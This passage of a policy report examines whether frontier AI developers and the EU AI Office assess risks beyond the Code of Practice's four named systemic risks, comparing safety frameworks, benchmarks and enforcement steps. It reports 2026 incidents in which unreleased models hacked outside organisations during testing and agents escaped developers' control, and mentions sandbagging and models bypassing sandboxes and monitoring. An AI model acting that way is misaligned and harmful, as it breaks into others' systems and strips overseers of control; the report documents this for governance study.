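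How far the Act covers incidents before a model's release is also disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raise this question. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament argue that current rules do not apply during research, testing or development. A Commission spokesman replied that the Act can be enforced from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

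The Code is clearer on this point for its signatories, who recognise that they should assess risks during development as well as after release. A developer may also have to update its report on a model already on the market after an incident involving a similar, unreleased model. The hacking incidents fall under cyber offence and loss of control, which are already listed, so they are little help in judging how developers respond to evidence of an unlisted risk.

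### How the routes compare

| Route | Who can start it | Evidence needed | Time | Legal force | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the Code | The AI Office | No fixed standard, but the risk must fit the Act's definition | Perhaps half a year, or longer for a full redraft | Companies that sign the new text must assess the risk | No revision apparent by late November 2026 |
| Guidance or information | The AI Office, the scientific panel, or another initiative that the AI Office has endorsed | No fixed standard | Days for a warning, months for detailed guidance | Signatories must take it into account, but may find the risk not systemic | Mostly guidance on procedure |
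| Qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk from a particular model | Two weeks for the AI Office to respond to a complete alert, plus preparation | The AI Office must evaluate the alert, but may close it | No alert made public |
| Developer's own update | The developer | Reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier assessment no longer holds | At least yearly for Frameworks and usually every six months for the most capable models | If the developer finds the risk systemic, it must test for it and decide whether it is acceptable | Hard to judge, because full Model Reports are usually confidential |

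### Who looks for new risks?

All these routes depend on somebody noticing a risk. In July 2025, the chairs warned that the AI Office seemed to lack the capacity to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They praised its staff but wrote that constant urgent deadlines made it "nobody's job" to study new developments and work out what they meant for the office. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on the most advanced models.

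The chairs also supported increasing the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. By October 2026, the entire office had around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said this was nowhere near enough for the risks involved. The staff total does not show how many people work on safety or whether any look for new risks full-time.

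The scientific panel fills part of the gap. Its members' expertise includes emergent systemic risks. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has appointed one of them, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, as Lead Scientific Adviser.

Before the Commission chose the panel's members, Zenner (2025) worried in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national quotas would keep out the people best able to spot new dangers. The rules reserve at least four-fifths of the places for nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and normally require at least one member from each country. Zenner wanted more specialists with direct experience of testing advanced models. The final panel includes some, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the testing organisation Apollo Research. But most members have academic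 jobs, so the panel is a poor substitute for a permanent unit.

The AI Office can also learn from developers about technical advances that are not yet public. Measure 7.5 requires developers' Model Reports to describe how a model changes the wider "systemic risk landscape", for example because a new design greatly improves its capabilities or because its reasoning is harder for humans to read. But the Code's examples are all technical, and a report limited to them would contain little about emotional dependence or the concentration of power.

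The Commission's advisers still consider Europe too dependent on companies for this kind of knowledge. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026), a joint statement by the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, calls for more capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them.

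## Do developers assess risks that the Code does not name?

Developers study some risks that the Code does not name, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publicly treat any of them as systemic. The three companies' safety frameworks cover only the Code's four risks. Work on other harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, takes place outside those frameworks, so a bad result does not trigger the Code's duties to bring in external evaluators or to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable.

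### What the published frameworks cover

Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain two frameworks, one that sets out the company's own approach and one written to comply with the law. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI has its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework*. When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google uses a single document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1 came out on 17 April.

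In the table below, a threshold or tier is a capability level that a company uses to decide whether a model needs more safeguards. The entries for Anthropic follow the summary in its *Voluntary Commitments*, where "assessed" means that the compliance framework covers the risk.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Threshold for chemical and biological weapons, all four kinds assessed | Threshold, plus a lower one for less severe harm | Three tiers, mainly about biological and chemical threats |
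| Cyber offence | Assessed | Threshold | Three tiers |
| Loss of control | Thresholds for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research | Thresholds for stealth and for automated AI research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | Assessed | Exploratory threshold | Discussed, no tier |
| Any further systemic risk | None named | None named | None named |
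| Search for unknown risks | General commitment to identify a wide range of risks | Short description of a process, with a commitment to keep looking | Mention of structured processes, without their steps |

Automated AI research comes closest to being a fifth risk. Google sets one threshold where a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, and another where it could replace any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. Google worries that such a model could worsen misuse and wider social risks as well as misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). This concern is somewhat broader than the Code's, which covers automated research only as a possible cause of losing control.

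Frameworks from other companies in 2025 covered fewer risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists a July 2025 version of Meta's framework and an August 2025 version of xAI's. Meta, which did not sign the Code, concentrated on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI divided its risks into malicious use and loss of control. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 covered weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Neither Meta nor Microsoft had a threshold for manipulation. These versions date from around the time the Code appeared, and later ones may differ.

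Coverage is also uneven within the four named risks. OpenAI's higher tiers for weapons describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and that physical barriers such as access to fissile material remain high. A company can therefore list a named risk without publishing a threshold for every part of it.

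### How OpenAI decides which risks to track

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains an explicit test for new risks. OpenAI measures a "Tracked Category" before each release that the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for the point when a model crosses a threshold. There are three such categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To join them, a risk must meet five criteria:

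- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could achieve the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and without frontier AI.
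- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Meta rejected the Code, but OpenAI, which signed it, credits Meta's framework as a partial source for the criteria it uses to choose risks.

OpenAI's criteria are stricter than the Code's. They require a risk to be measurable, which the Code does not. They also require it to be fast or irreversible, while the Code treats these only as reasons to consider a risk systemic. The Code also covers harm to fundamental rights, which is hard to express in deaths or dollars.

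OpenAI's novelty criterion probably covers more risks than the Code's. Under the Code, a developer can drop a risk if older models cause the same harm just as readily. OpenAI compares the outcome with what people could do without frontier AI. A danger that first appeared with a 2023 model can therefore still count as net new in 2026, so a risk does not leave the list merely because it has become common.

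Emotional dependence on chatbots would probably not meet the last criterion. Researchers could measure it, and it might seriously harm thousands of people, but the harm would build up over months, and OpenAI could change the model once it noticed. Concentration of power might be irreversible, but it would be hard to test for, because the danger depends on who controls a model as well as on what the model can do.

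The case for these filters is reasonable. A threshold that nobody can measure will never trigger a safeguard. Slow and reversible harms leave time to respond after release, so it makes sense to focus pre-release testing on sudden disasters. But a company will notice a slow harm only if it is looking for one, and it may be reluctant to change a feature that keeps users coming back.

The measurability requirement could turn the streetlight effect into a rule. OpenAI partly guards against this with "Research Categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. It commits to developing threat models and tests for them, and its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the evidence justifies a change. The framework lists five:

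- long-range autonomy
- sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently in a safety test from how it behaves in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

All five concern loss of control or weapons, both of which the Code already names. OpenAI could use this category to study how AI might concentrate power or damage public mental health, but it has not added either topic.

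OpenAI's first framework, the 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, committed the company to keep running a process to identify categories of catastrophic risk that were still unknown. The 2025 version relies on a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on OpenAI's own research, outside experts and government. OpenAI reviews the tracked categories periodically, or when it learns significant new information. That process could still discover a new risk, but the 2025 version commits OpenAI less clearly to searching for one.

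### The removal and partial return of persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a risk category. The company removed it in April 2025, a month after the third draft of the Code kept harmful manipulation among its four named risks. OpenAI argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions at the level of society, and that persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It promised to handle the subject through its rules on political uses of its products and investigations of misuse.

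OpenAI did not list difficulty of measurement among its reasons for dropping persuasion, so an inability to test for the risk does not fully explain the decision. It had already written thresholds for the category. Under the most serious one, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests. Thezvi accepts that society must help to deal with persuasion but considers that a poor excuse for dropping the category.

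The objection is convincing for the extreme case of a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Such a model could surely cause thousands of deaths, for example by persuading people to refuse treatment in an epidemic. OpenAI's argument is more convincing for ordinary propaganda, where the damage depends heavily on how the message spreads. The company could have kept the extreme case as a Research Category while it gathered evidence.

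Shyam Krishna, a researcher at the policy institute RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach and might no longer treat persuasion as a core risk. That was accurate for about a year, until OpenAI restored harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. OpenAI wrote the framework to satisfy the EU Code and a California law on frontier AI.

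OpenAI has reinstated manipulation as a risk, but it estimates the probability and severity of harm only for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. It says its work on manipulation is still at an early stage. The section on manipulation refers to a "risk tier" without defining one, although the Code requires measurable tiers for each of the four named risks. The public document is only a summary, so the unpublished Framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain these tiers.

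OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release handles many of these risks better than testing beforehand. A company can detect an influence operation by observing how groups of accounts behave, which no test of an unreleased model can reveal. But monitoring starts only after people have access, so it does not help the company decide whether to release the model.

The two OpenAI frameworks also define serious harm very differently. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework's definition includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Despite these lower figures, its risk categories are exactly the Code's four. The single-incident wording fits attacks and accidents better than harm spread thinly across millions of users.

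### Google's approach and the influence of the Code

Google moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI by announcing a threshold for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the final Code appeared (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the current version, a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in important contexts, making severe harm more likely. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

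Google looks for the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. It does not publish a checklist like OpenAI's, so outsiders have less to hold the company to, but this approach allowed Google to include a risk while research on it was still immature.

Google also developed a way to test manipulation before release. Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments in which researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each participant to use no AI, a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, or a model not explicitly steered towards it. Afterwards the researchers measured attitudes again and observed what participants did. The method covers both efficacy (whether manipulation works) and propensity (how readily a model attempts it).

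An experiment like this cannot predict a whole election campaign, in which people also talk to friends and hear competing arguments. But it gives some warning before release and weakens the case for relying on monitoring alone.

The timing suggests but does not prove that the Code influenced Google's decision. Google attributed the September update to work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice, and it may have been planning a manipulation threshold anyway. Google may also have influenced the Code, since companies took part in drafting it.

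The case for influence is stronger for version 3.1, because its new step on risk identification follows the Code closely. Google identifies potential risks, analyses their characteristics and decides which could be significant or severe, taking into account the "characteristics, capabilities, propensities, and affordances" of its models. (Affordances are the circumstances that affect what a model can do, such as access to tools.) *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a blog post by members of the research organisation GovAI, says the clearer process is helpful for understanding how Google meets some of its regulatory obligations.

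Google also commits to keep checking for "other risk domains" and to update its approach when it finds one. Its yearly review may lead to new domains. This is a clearer public commitment to look beyond the named risks than OpenAI's framework makes. However, Google has not published a list of what it considered, and the April 2026 version of its framework merged misalignment with automated AI research but added no new domain.

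Legal requirements are clearly one cause of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer frameworks, but those requirements do not come only from the EU. Anthropic presented its compliance framework as a response to California's SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI uses one document for both California and the EU. This makes the Code's effect difficult to separate from SB 53's, although the wording of OpenAI's four categories follows the Code closely.

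Much of the list is older than either law. The testing organisation METR says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and that the first company piloted one that September. OpenAI was already tracking weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy in its 2023 framework. The Code's drafters could build on categories that companies had chosen for themselves.

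The Code's most likely effect is that companies now cover all four named risks somewhere in their published frameworks. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is the best example, because the company had removed the subject a year earlier and brought it back in a legal compliance document. For unlisted risks, the open-ended duty may have led to longer internal discussions, but it has not produced a new category that the public can see.

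### Tests outside the frameworks

Developers examine some harms that the Code lists only as examples. OpenAI writes in its Preparedness Framework that it studies how its models affect emotional well-being and works to prevent bias in its products. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The announcement followed public concern about users in distress, and OpenAI did not attribute the change to the Code.

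Anthropic was doing similar work before the Code was finished. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, the document on tests and safeguards published with the model in May 2025, included tests for political and discriminatory bias and an assessment of the model's own welfare. The Code mentions "non-human welfare" among its examples but does not specify whether this includes AI.

Google likewise explains that its other responsibility practices deal with risks outside the scope of its Frontier Safety Framework. So the frameworks' focus on weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control does not mean that these companies ignore other risks.

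The Code's duties for systemic risks do not apply to an ordinary product test. If the result is bad, the company may well delay or change the model, but it makes that decision by its own rules.

A separate process can also have advantages. Staff who work on eating disorders or discrimination may achieve more through product design and cooperation with clinicians than through a framework built around capability thresholds. OpenAI makes a similar point when it says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the gravest dangers receive attention in proportion to their size. But an outsider cannot tell whether a company moved a risk to another team after careful analysis or because that team's process was less demanding.

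### What independent comparisons can detect

Published comparisons are better for finding gaps in how companies treat named risks than for finding unlisted risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares companies' texts with the Code's measures on identifying risks, writing scenarios and open-ended testing. It is more relevant here than a comparison of thresholds would be, because it measures the texts against the open-ended duty. It is part of the institute's index of AI companies, which also covers the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

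The index dates from November 2025, so it is of limited use for judging current practice. It compared the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google's framework. Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance frameworks and Google's version 3.1 all came later. Because the index compares texts, a company also gets credit for describing a process, whether or not it carries the process out well.

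Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a related method in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*. For each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft, they collected relevant passages from companies' public documents. These passages help establish what companies had already promised before the final Code, but they cannot show what changed afterwards. A relevant passage also does not prove that a company would have complied.

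METR's study covers twelve companies with published safety policies and is designed to identify what those policies share. If only one of the companies tracked concentration of power, the study could easily leave it out.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides a better standard for this question. It describes a hypothetical developer that follows the Code. In the August 2025 version, the developer's published model cards list the risks it considered and its reasons for including or excluding each.

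METR does not present the document as its ideal framework, but the document shows that publishing the rejected candidates is practical and that the explanation need not reveal how to build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. Neither Google's nor OpenAI's published framework lists rejected candidates. OpenAI writes only that its definition "currently addresses" the four categories.

### Did the incidents of 2026 fall outside the list?

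The most prominent surprises of 2026 involved risks named in the Code, in areas where the companies' safeguards were incomplete. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems and that Anthropic found its models had broken into real systems during evaluations. These incidents led to the EU investigations of the two companies.

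These attacks fit loss of control better than cyber offence, which the Code describes mainly in terms of help for malicious people. The attacks arose in the developers' own tests, and OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes a model that evades its developer's or user's controls.

OpenAI had already described the danger in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which warned that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxes (isolated environments for running software) and monitoring, and that this could damage OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. Cyber was the only tracked category in which a high level of capability required safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises this as a concern.

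The greater weakness was in when and where those safeguards applied. The Preparedness Framework concentrated on deployments but allowed for testing during development if OpenAI's forecasts justified it. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to OpenAI's released models and only "in some cases" to internal use. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools.

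After the incident, OpenAI extended that monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI also strengthened the isolation of its research systems and paused some training for two weeks.

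OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework so that safeguards apply across training and deployment. The announced changes concern when and how OpenAI controls its models. OpenAI did not mention adding new risk categories or returning persuasion to the framework. Version 2, from April 2025, appears to have remained the latest published text into the autumn.

A longer list of risks would probably not have prevented these breaches. But the breaches are weak evidence that the four named risks are enough, because the harms most likely to be missing from the list are also among the least likely to produce a recognisable incident. A hacking victim can detect an intrusion and date it, whereas if chatbots were slowly making large numbers of people more isolated, there might be no single event to investigate.

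### What remains confidential

The AI Office is much better placed than the public to know whether developers assess risks that the Code does not name. Under the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a full Model Report must describe how the developer searched for risks across the broad types in Appendix 1.1, so the AI Office can check whether the developer considered an unlisted risk.

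The public gets much less information under Measure 10.2. Signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but it need not include the candidate risks that the developer rejected.

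A signatory need not publish a summary of a Model Report if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. If all its models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its Framework either. The largest companies publish more than this minimum, partly because California requires publication. Several had published frameworks before any law required it.

A public framework that names only the Code's four risks does not show how carefully the company considered others. The company may have studied concentration of power for months and found good reasons to exclude it, or it may equally have spent an afternoon on the whole list. It could also have identified a fifth systemic risk and left it out of its public summary, but this is less likely because it is hard to omit an entire risk from an honest description of the results.

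OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. That should include the addition of a fifth risk, but OpenAI has made no similar promise about risks that it examines and decides to leave out.

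## Do regulators and outside evaluators test for risks that are not named?

The AI Office has hired contractors to develop tests for "sociotechnical" risks, which are outside the four risks named in the Code. There is no public sign that it has used such a test on a model. Since its enforcement powers began in August 2026, it has mostly asked developers about security, outside evaluators and the monitoring of models in use. Developers can fully answer these questions about risk management without discussing any risk beyond the four.

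Researchers outside the AI Office test some unlisted properties heavily, especially factual accuracy and social bias. But the best-known of these tests are older than the Code.

### Powers to request information and evaluate models

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that a provider must keep under the Act, including its risk assessments, and "any additional information" the Commission needs to check compliance, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. A formal request must state its legal basis, purpose and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

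Signatories have to record the key decisions in their risk assessments, so the AI Office could use this power to ask each of them which unlisted risks it considered and why it dropped some. If several companies had dropped emotional dependence because older models cause it too, the Office would know where its guidance was most needed.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can run its own tests on a model after consulting the board of member state representatives. It can do this to check compliance when a company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, for example after a qualified alert. An investigation can concern risks other than the Code's four. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

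Before August 2026 the Commission depended on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber that spring, but that the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, said that from 2 August the Commission would be able to request access for evaluation (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*).

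### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered:

- protection of the models against physical, human and AI-related threats
- evaluations by independent outsiders
- monitoring of the models once they are on the market

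The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. It concerned those summaries and compliance with copyright rules.

Other accounts describe this division differently. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), a Commission spokesman says the 30-odd companies had to explain their safety and security measures and how they train their models. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026) also describes the companies' replies as concerning safety and security, and reports that the Commission was still reviewing them on 11 October. It is therefore unclear how many companies had to answer questions about systemic risk.

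None of the reported subjects is an unlisted risk. The question about monitoring comes closest, since a company might reply that it tracks emotional reliance among its users. But the Commission has not published the requests or the replies, or named the recipients. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the safety requests left out some providers because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The public would not see any discussion of unlisted risks in that dialogue either.

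In October, Virkkunen confirmed the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had attacked outside organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office again asked about security, external evaluation and usage monitoring. Virkkunen also referred to agents that had escaped the control of Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. Outside testing can evidently also create hazards, although this one, loss of control, is already on the Code's list.

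The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that a request for information is a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Such a request does not mean that the company has broken the law. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation of any model under Article 92.

The Commission handled the Grok images of January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission had no enforcement powers over model providers at the time, so the case doesn't show what it would do now.

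### Meetings with signatories and workshops for evaluators

The AI Office also holds Signatory Taskforce meetings with companies that have signed the Code. The third meeting dealt with forecasting and harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Participants considered combining the companies' estimates of when models will reach dangerous capability levels into one industry forecast. A combined forecast would help most with risks that have defined capability tiers. The Code always requires such tiers for the four named risks.

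The taskforce discussed how to write realistic manipulation scenarios involving chatbots, apps and AI-generated content that spreads widely. These scenarios are meant to guide testing. If one featured a companion app that isolates its user, developers might test for emotional dependence as part of testing for manipulation. CADE does not mention such a scenario in its account.

The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered "marginal-risk" clauses as well as the analysis of real use. These clauses allow a company to go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released one that may be unsafe. CADE reports that the AI Office insisted such clauses are for exceptional circumstances and need appropriate safeguards.

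Two days earlier, experts from 19 organisations had discussed a proposed system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence at a workshop. The AI Office wants evaluators to have expertise in the subject, skill in assessing systemic risk, and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. On 21 October, the European Commission published the AI Office's report on the workshop, which gives the office's current views and may change.

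Scoring evaluators on their record could favour established kinds of testing. A group that has tested several models for biological risks can easily show relevant experience. Psychologists who study dependence on chatbots may know more about that harm but may never have assessed a frontier model. The size of this advantage will depend largely on how many points the AI Office gives for knowledge of the subject.

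A workshop on embedded evaluation, planned for January 2027, is more promising for unlisted risks. In embedded evaluation, independent evaluators get "employee-like access" to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks which systemic risks suit this approach and how evaluators could expand the scope of their work partway through. For example, an evaluator studying cyber offence might find in the company's logs that a model encourages eating disorders. A right to widen the assessment would let the evaluator investigate this instead of leaving it to the developer.

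### The tender's fifth risk

The AI Office went beyond the Code's four listed risks most clearly in its 2025 tender for technical help. Five of the tender's six lots (separate contracts) were on "specific systemic risks". Four of these match the Code's list, and the fifth covers sociotechnical risks. The notice appears in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The notice does not define "sociotechnical". The word usually refers to harms that depend on how people and institutions use a technology as well as on the technology itself. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post that encouraged researchers to bid, gave bias, discrimination and threats to free speech as examples. The Commission described this category as a systemic risk, which is hard to reconcile with the reading that the Act covers only the Code's four risks.

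The five risk lots share a set of tasks, though their scope varies:

- workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds
- new evaluation tools that only the Commission can use
- adaptation of existing public tests
- a standard procedure and template for assessing risk
- complex evaluations on request, such as red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) and studies of how much a model helps an attacker
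- regular briefings on new models, sources of risk and incidents

The sixth lot provides software and methods for testing AI agents on any of these risks.

Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare the Code, won the sociotechnical lot. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Work began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. The team will model the risks, develop tools to identify and assess them, report regularly on new developments and evaluate models when asked.

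The research nonprofit FAR.AI leads another lot, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and will carry out red-teaming for the lot on manipulation (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026)).

Most of the money goes to the four named risks. Their lots total €6.8 million, according to the forum post. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the whole tender at €9.08 million, which leaves about €2.3 million for sociotechnical risks and the agent software combined.

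The new tools will be private to the Commission, which makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. This secrecy also means the public may never learn whether the AI Office has tested a model for large-scale discrimination, or what it found.

### What the existing tests cover

Public benchmarks for the risks named in the Code vary widely in maturity, and some unlisted properties have better tests than some listed ones. Vanschoren (2025) reviewed these benchmarks for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. He called cybersecurity testing "quite mature", with suites that cover autonomous attacks and phishing, among other things. Testing for manipulation and loss of control was still at an early stage.

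He also found that the Code puts more emphasis on security and misuse, and less on content problems such as bias, than most traditional AI safety research does. One survey he cites counted 144 safety datasets on subjects including social bias, toxic content and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users. The study reflects his opinion, not the Commission's, and is based on the third draft of the Code. His account of which fields are immature may also have become outdated since 2025.

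In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured the mismatch. They reviewed documents from five large developers to see which benchmarks the companies used, then chose five common ones and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. For each question, they recorded which of 22 properties from the Code it tests: 13 capabilities, such as autonomy, and 9 propensities, such as discriminatory bias.

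Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, sorted the questions. To check its sorting, human experts also classified 597 of the questions. Agreement between the model and the experts was 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Property in the Code | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (to present false information as fact) | 104,640 | 53.7% |
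| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 18.6% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.3% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.01% |
| Autonomy | 5 | under 0.01% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

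A question can count towards several properties. The paper's totals also differ by a few percent between tables, which does not affect the pattern.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the properties under the Code's four risks. Harmful manipulation had 88.2 percent coverage, compared with 1.7 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8 percent for cyber offence and 0.4 percent for loss of control.

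The figure for manipulation is misleading because it includes every question about hallucination and bias, although a model can get a fact wrong without manipulating anyone. The researchers also added up the totals for each property, so a question with two relevant labels counts twice. Only 642 questions directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception. The figure for loss of control is misleading too, because 813 of its 844 questions are about misalignment, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

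Similar caution applies to the hallucination total. Almost 89,000 of those questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, where any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. The standard MMLU test has only about 14,000 questions, but the study's figure of 115,700 matches the full downloadable dataset, which includes nearly 100,000 extra training questions. Much of the corpus therefore probably consists of questions that developers don't use to score their models.

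The zeros are accurate for these six benchmarks but not for testing in general. The team left out SecureBio, a specialised biological test that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and coding benchmarks, which may bear on cyber offence. Developers also run private tests. A check on 597 questions would include very few examples of the rarest properties, so the good kappa scores are weak evidence that the language model would identify a question about evading oversight. Prandi and colleagues appropriately conclude only that public benchmarks are not enough on their own to show compliance.

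### Named but untested, tested but unnamed

These figures combine two problems with different remedies. Every signatory must assess loss of control, which includes the ability to evade human oversight, but none of the six benchmarks has a question about that ability, so someone has to build a test for it. Tests for discriminatory bias already exist, but the Code doesn't name bias as a risk, so a signatory can run a test, publish the score and still decide that bias is not systemic.

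A property can be tested heavily but narrowly. One benchmark, BBQ, supplies about 96 percent of the questions on bias. Prandi and colleagues describe BBQ's view of discrimination as mainly Western. Its questions about stereotypes also cannot measure what happens when hundreds of employers screen applicants with the same model.

Some risks have neither a name in the Code nor an established test, and a study like *Bench-2-CoP* cannot find them. Its categories come from the Code, so it has none for concentration of power or emotional dependence and cannot show whether benchmarks cover them. Sycophancy tests cover a small part of emotional dependence. They measure whether a model flatters people, but not whether someone who has talked to it every evening for six months has stopped seeing friends.

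### Finding a risk that has no benchmark

A benchmark with fixed questions can only measure what its writers thought of. Vanschoren recommends adding red-teaming and continuous monitoring after release because benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms from advanced capabilities.

Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 show what open-ended red-teaming can find. When researchers left two copies of the model to talk to each other with no task, the conversations tended to turn to consciousness and then to spiritual themes, although nobody had trained the model to do this. The behaviour did no obvious harm, but no benchmark would have tested for it. The method's weakness is that a tester who spends a week with a model cannot observe a harm that takes a year to develop.

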